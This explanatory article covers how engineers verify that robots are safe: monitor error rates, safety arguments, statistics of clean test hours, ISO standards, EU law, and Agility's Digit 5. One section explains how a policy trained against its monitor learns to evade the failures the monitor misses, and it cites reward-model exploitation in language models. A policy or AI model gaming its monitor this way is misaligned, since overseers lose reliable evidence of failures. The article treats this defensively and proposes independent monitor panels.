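To measure how often a monitor misses failures, engineers have to produce and label failures. For the cup arm, they could stage 60 spills with water. If the monitor caught all 60, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate would be about 5%, provided real spills resemble the staged ones.

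In *No Free Checker*, Wan and colleagues argue that this kind of trade-off is unavoidable. They compared about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour by *availability* (how cheap, early and frequent a verdict is) and *credibility* (how much we can learn about the task from a good score), and found that credibility falls as availability rises. For example, human judgments are credible but expensive, while a policy's own uncertainty takes almost no effort to obtain but describes the policy rather than the task.

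That is a pattern across families of methods, and the survey doesn't measure credibility on a common scale or prove that the trade-off is necessary. For instance, a distance check in a simulator is exact and takes little compute. The trade-off returns on a real robot, where the same check needs a camera and an estimate of the distance.

The survey also audits 13 datasets and benchmarks that researchers use to show that such judges work or to rank policies with them. Eleven measured the judge's errors on the kind of data it would be applied to. The other two use a vision-language model to score videos generated by a world model, without measuring its errors on generated videos. GE-Sim 2.0, one of the eleven, tested the same judge on generated and recorded videos of the same tasks and found that its accuracy differed by eight percentage points.

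A measured error rate can still be unreliable. Wan and colleagues criticise agreement rates reported without a confidence interval, or without showing whether the judge or the human label was wrong. Provael, a safety tool in the survey, reports that its check for successful attacks gave a positive result in 2 of 50 runs without any attack. That is 4%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 14%.

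### Training a policy against its monitor

A monitor's measured error rate may no longer apply once engineers use the monitor to train the policy. Suppose the cup arm spills in 100 of 1,000 runs, and the monitor catches 95 of the spills but misses the five in which the liquid is clear. If training penalises every run with an alarm, the policy learns to avoid the 95 detected spills but not the other five. In another 1,000 runs, the monitor raises no alarms and misses all five remaining spills, so its miss rate has risen from 5% to 100%.

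Conformal margins fail for the same reason, since the retrained policy's runs no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. Engineers can recalibrate after every round of training or use methods that recalibrate continuously, whose guarantees hold only in the long run. The betting tests need no calibration runs, so their limit on false alarms still holds after the policy changes, as long as the certificate is valid for the new policy, but they have no similar guarantee on their miss rate.

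Wan and colleagues recommend using both the monitor from training and a panel of other monitors to score the policy before and after training. If the training monitor's score rises by 30 points and the panel's by 10, the panel's scores support only a third of the gain. They also suggest searching for failures that the training monitor accepts.

Most of the evidence that this problem becomes serious comes from language models. Researchers have measured how far training a language model can raise its reward model score before real performance falls, and have found gains under a weak judge that an independent panel did not confirm. The survey cites no equivalent measurement for robots, and no shared benchmark of how easily a policy can exploit a learned monitor. It infers the risk from the similar use of scores in robot training. That inference is reasonable for a policy trained against its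 monitor, or for a planner that keeps proposing actions until one passes. But a fixed policy that was never trained on the monitor's outputs has not been optimized to exploit its errors, so an error rate measured on ordinary runs remains informative.

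## From checked rules to a claim that a robot is safe

Proofs, shields and monitors each support part of a safety claim. To sell the cup arm, a manufacturer has to combine them into one argument, which also depends on assumptions about the kitchen and the people in it.

### Six premises and a narrow conclusion

Suppose the arm runs behind a shield that brakes whenever an action fails the check. The manufacturer needs these premises:

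1. The written rules capture the harms, so nobody gets hurt while the arm obeys every rule.
2. The model contains the real motion of the arm and the person.
3. The estimates, with their error margins, contain the true state.
4. The checker is sound for the written rules and finishes in time.
5. Every command passes through the checker before the motors act on it.
6. The fallback works from every state in which the checker may call on it.

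If the arm also starts in a safe state, then it breaks no listed rule under these conditions. An engineer needs the premise about harms only to get from "breaks no listed rule" to "hurts nobody", and no theorem about the robot can establish that premise. The manufacturer should therefore claim only that the arm breaks no listed rule, and should state which arm, loads, speeds and room the claim covers and how fast people may move.

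| Premise | Evidence for the cup arm | Who can supply it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules capture the harms | A hazard analysis of this kitchen, injury research, records of near misses | The installer, with the people who work beside the arm | The arm leaves a scalding cup within a child's reach, and the log shows no violation |
| Model contains the motion | Brake tests with a full load, repeated as the brakes wear; measurements of how fast people reach | The arm's maker, the operator, biomechanics laboratories | The arm stops too late |
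| Estimates contain the state | Camera distances compared with motion tracking, in this kitchen's light and with varied clothing | The sensor's maker and the installer | The checker passes an action that is safe only for the wrong position |
| Checker is sound and on time | A proof that a second tool confirms; worst-case timing on the arm's own processor | The checker's developer and an outside reviewer | A dangerous command passes, or the verdict comes after the last moment to brake |
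| Every command passes through | A review of wiring and software; attempts to move the arm in maintenance mode and just after a restart | The installer and an outside assessor | An unchecked command moves the arm |
| Fallback works | Stops from full speed and during power cuts; failure data for the brakes | The brake's maker and the installer | The checker rejects the action and the arm still hits the person |

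No single company holds all this evidence. For example, the arm's maker can measure how well the brakes work but can't know that a child visits the kitchen on Saturdays.

Strong evidence for one premise does little to support the others. If the engineers are 99% sure of each of the six premises, they can be at least 94% sure that all six hold, because their doubts add up to at most 6%, whether or not the doubts are related. A flawless proof that the checker is sound and on time would raise this minimum to only 95%.

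### What clean hours can show

Testing the whole robot seems to avoid the premises, because a test includes the real brakes, the real camera and real people. The difficulty is the number of tests, which follows from the rule of three in the first section. The rule itself has a short derivation. If each independent trial fails with probability $p$, then $n$ trials pass without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

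$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

since $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$. The same calculation works for hours of operation if failures occur at a constant rate. To show fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, a manufacturer needs about three million clean hours. One arm running day and night would take 342 years. A fleet of 150 robots working 20 hours a day would take 1,000 days, with the same policy and cameras throughout. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

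Testers can save time by staging only the dangerous moments. Suppose somebody reaches across the arm's path twice an hour. One failure in a million hours is then one failure in two million reaches, and showing that rate takes six million staged reaches without a failure. Testing with a dummy hand every ten seconds, day and night, would still take almost two years, and the dummy's movements would differ from those of a hurried cook.

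Testing each premise separately helps only if some premises allow better evidence than a count of clean hours. If the permitted failure rate is divided equally among six premises, each must meet a limit one-sixth as high, which takes 18 million clean hours to show by counting. A proof about the checker, however, covers every input, and a brake test gives a distance as well as a pass or a fail. If 59 stops from full speed all stay under 10.5 centimetres, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of similar stops do. If the distances also lie within a few millimetres of each other, the mechanics of the brake give good reason to trust a limit of 12 centimetres far more than the count of stops alone would justify.

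Tests are much better at disproving a premise than at establishing one. A single stop of 17 centimetres is enough to show that the model's braking rate is wrong.

### Performance levels

Makers of safety equipment use the standard ISO 13849 and rarely wait for the finished machine to run for millions of hours without a dangerous failure. The standard rates the parts of a control system that carry out a safety function, such as stopping the arm when somebody crosses a line. Its five performance levels run from a to e, with e the most demanding. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* puts the probability of a dangerous failure at level d between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the safety function unable to act when somebody needs it.

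Engineers calculate this probability from data on components. Suppose the stop function of the cup arm uses a laser scanner, a safety controller and brakes, with dangerous failure rates of 2, 1 and 3 per ten million hours. The function needs all three, so the rates add up to 6 per ten million hours, which is within level d. The component rates come from tests and field records of many similar parts, which cover far more hours than one robot could. To earn the rating, the function must also meet the standard's requirements for redundancy, fault detection and software development.

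The rating describes how often the safety function fails, but not whether it covers every hazard. Suppose the scanner protects only the area in front of the arm, and the elbow hits a person behind the arm once every 2,000 hours. That is 5,000 collisions in ten million hours, more than 800 times the rate at which the stop function fails.

A learned person detector can miss people even when its hardware never fails. It might miss one approach in 10,000, perhaps because of a dark sleeve against a dark shelf. With two approaches an hour, that is one miss every 5,000 hours, a rate 200 times the upper limit for level d. A calculation based on component failures doesn't include these misses, because no component has broken. *Built for the Real World*, in which the American humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics describes its approach to safety, names ISO/IEC TS 22440 as the most relevant standard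 for AI in safety functions. The company wants work on AI in safety functions to cover measured performance, including the detection of AI failures, and monitoring after deployment for conditions that nobody anticipated.

### Standards and law in October 2026

In the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, Part 1 covers the industrial robot and Part 2 covers the application and its installation, which is roughly how the table of premises divides the evidence. The new edition uses the term "collaborative application" in place of "collaborative robot", because an arm that is harmless with a sponge can be dangerous with a knife. ISO 10218 is the natural standard for the cup arm in an industrial workplace. For a private kitchen, the manufacturer would instead use ISO 13482, which covers service robots.

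Existing standards don't fully cover industrial robots that have to balance. According to the proposal for ISO 25785-1, published by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and ISO 13482 doesn't address industrial settings. The new standard is meant to fill this gap by covering industrial mobile robots, with legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

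In June 2026 ISO listed the text as a committee draft, open for comment by the committee's members. In a talk that ZDNet Korea reported in February, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, said that ISO approved the project in May 2025 and that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, aiming to publish around May 2028. She also pointed out that a standard is not a law, although manufacturers have little choice about following it once customers or regulators ask for certification.

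Even if published, the draft would not cover many uses of such robots. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it does not cover a humanoid in a shop or a home. A separate Part 2 will set requirements for integrating the robot into a particular application.

Researchers haven't closed the gap either. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focus on physical safety and fewer on standards, and that research lags in adopting the key safety standards.

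European law is more specific about learning. The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It singles out safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that perform safety functions, and machines that contain such systems. For both, a notified body, an outside assessor authorised by a member state, must examine the safety system or the manufacturer's quality system before the manufacturer can declare that the product conforms. The risk assessment must include hazards that could arise as the behaviour evolves in the way the manufacturer intends.

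Whether these provisions apply depends on which part of the robot performs the safety function. If the cup arm's policy is learned but a laser scanner and a conventional controller stop the arm, the learned policy does not by itself trigger the outside assessment. If a neural network detects whether a person is there, and the stop depends on its output, the provisions may apply. The word "self-evolving" clearly fits a detector that keeps learning in service, but many person detectors do not keep learning, and it is less clear whether the word covers networks whose parameters the manufacturer freezes before sale.

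DIN, the German standards body, reports that a European version of ISO 25785-1, numbered prEN ISO 25785-1, is also in preparation. If the European Commission later lists it in the EU's Official Journal, robots that follow it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

### Agility's Digit 5

By Agility Robotics' own account, the third generation of its two-legged warehouse robot, Digit, at first had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added an external safety controller, but the robot fell if it lost contact with the controller. The safety device had added a hazard because the fallback didn't work for a machine that needs power to stand.

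The next design gave Digit an onboard safety controller, to step in when the main software fails or makes a bad decision, and a "category 1" stop, which brings the robot to a controlled halt before cutting the power. Agility stated in a March 2025 Business Wire release that the controller provides safety functions at performance level d. But the company acknowledges that this was not enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby, and it kept every deployed Digit behind physical barriers.

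Digit 5, which Agility unveiled on 15 September 2026, is meant to work without those barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that it uses AI algorithms and new sensors to recognise when people are near, and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. According to techAU, the robot can also move around people, and a separate safety controller triggers these responses if somebody comes too close. In McKinsey's interview *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive had already said of operating safely near people, "It's a hard problem to solve, but we have solved it."

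All of this comes from the company. Neither Claims Journal nor techAU reports an outside test of how often the detector misses a person, how far away it detects one, or how long the robot takes to stop or sit. The launch coverage does include one figure that bears on reliability, the more than 65,000 hours that Digit robots have worked at customers' sites. Even if none of those hours included a dangerous failure, the 95% upper bound would be

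$$\frac{3}{65{,}000} \approx 4.6 \times 10^{-5}\ \text{per hour},$$

or about one failure in 22,000 hours, 46 times the upper limit for level d. The hours are also weak evidence for the new function, because earlier models did that work behind barriers. They may well be good evidence that Digit can carry bins all day without breaking down.

Approvals so far are narrower than the claims based on them. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports that an earlier model of the company's Digit robot passed a field evaluation at an online retailer's warehouse. The evaluator was a test laboratory recognised by OSHA, the American workplace safety agency. Agility calls the robot "regulatory-approved" on that basis, but also notes that such evaluations are specific to one site. The evaluation therefore supports a claim only about that model as installed at that warehouse.

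techAU reports only that Agility expects Digit 5 to receive a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU law. It adds that the robot still has to ship and complete certification. Early access should begin in the first half of 2027 and general availability by the end of that year, so most or all European deliveries would fall under the new Machinery Regulation. Agility plans to run its detection of people on an NVIDIA computing platform, and the company may need a notified body if EU assessors treat that detection as a learned safety function.

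The platform's credentials are not a certificate for Digit 5. NVIDIA announced that several certification companies recognise its inspection laboratory as part of their process, and it offered developers early access to its Halos Core safety software.

The premise about the fallback is much harder to establish for a robot that has to balance than for the cup arm. Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and stands 1.81 metres tall. It would release about twice as much energy in the same fall as the 60-kilogram robot in the section on shields, and it can hit somebody standing up to about 1.8 metres away, or farther if it is holding a box. Sitting down removes most of this danger, but only once the robot is fully seated. Suppose sitting takes two seconds and a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. The person covers 3.2 metres in that time, so the robot has to start sitting when they are still 5 metres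 away. If a worker steps out from behind a rack 2 metres away, the robot has no time to sit. It can still stop and stay balanced, but the worker's safety then depends on the balance controller, the leg motors and the power supply all continuing to work.

Mint reports that Neura Robotics designed its 80-kilogram humanoid to try to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, to collapse onto itself. Dexmate avoids legs and puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low. It seems easier to argue that a wheeled robot is safe, because it can use braking as its fallback. But it gives up climbing stairs, which is one reason to build a robot with legs.

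### Is a small certified layer enough?

Many engineers would argue that a small certified safety layer makes verifying the policy unnecessary. The shield theorem supports this view, because its guarantee holds whatever the policy proposes. Engineers can check a few thousand lines of safety code thoroughly, and developers can retrain the policy every week without touching that code. Factories have long protected people this way, with scanners and safety-rated stops around machines whose task software nobody has proved correct. Designers can also reduce the remaining risk. Brad Porter of Cobot, which makes wheeled robots with arms, told Mint that the risks need to be kept in perspective, because such robots can move at walking speed and don't need a crushing grip.

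The opposing view is that general-purpose robots have hazards that such a layer cannot detect. Brandt argues in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit* that a power cut, defect or software error can make a balancing robot fall, that such robots may need up to performance level e, and that specialised machines are easier to validate. Brandt is chief technology officer of Universal Robots, which sells robot arms, so the company stands to gain if buyers agree. The physical argument doesn't depend on that interest, though, and Agility's experience with its external controller supports it.

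The safety layer for a humanoid is also larger than the one for the cup arm, which can stop safely with a scanner, a controller and brakes. A humanoid that works among people in a warehouse needs a program that recognises people, usually a learned network, and a fallback that can keep the robot balanced. Amit Goel of NVIDIA told Mint that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to exchange information often and with more context. That could reduce needless stops, but it weakens the separation that the first view relies on. If a message from the policy can make the safety layer allow more, engineers have to verify that message too.

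Other hazards arise from what the robot does with objects, whatever its speed or distance from people. A household robot might pour drain cleaner into a drinking glass, or put a heavy pan on the edge of a high shelf. A checker that measures distance and force would not stop either action. The cup arm performs one task with one kind of object, so its installer can review a fairly complete list of such mistakes. A robot that can put 200 objects in any of 50 places has 10,000 possible combinations. If 1% of them are dangerous, somebody has to identify those 100 combinations.

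The disagreement is easier to resolve one rule at a time. If the layer can check a rule and its fallback is safe, a proof about the policy would add little protection, although a better policy would cause fewer stops. If nobody has written down a hazard, verifying the policy wouldn't help either, because an offline verifier also needs a specification. The hazards of general-purpose robots are therefore a much better reason to limit what the robot may do than to attempt larger proofs. A manufacturer can release tasks one at a time, each with its own hazard analysis and list of permitted objects, and add a rule whenever an accident or near miss reveals a harm the existing rules don't cover.
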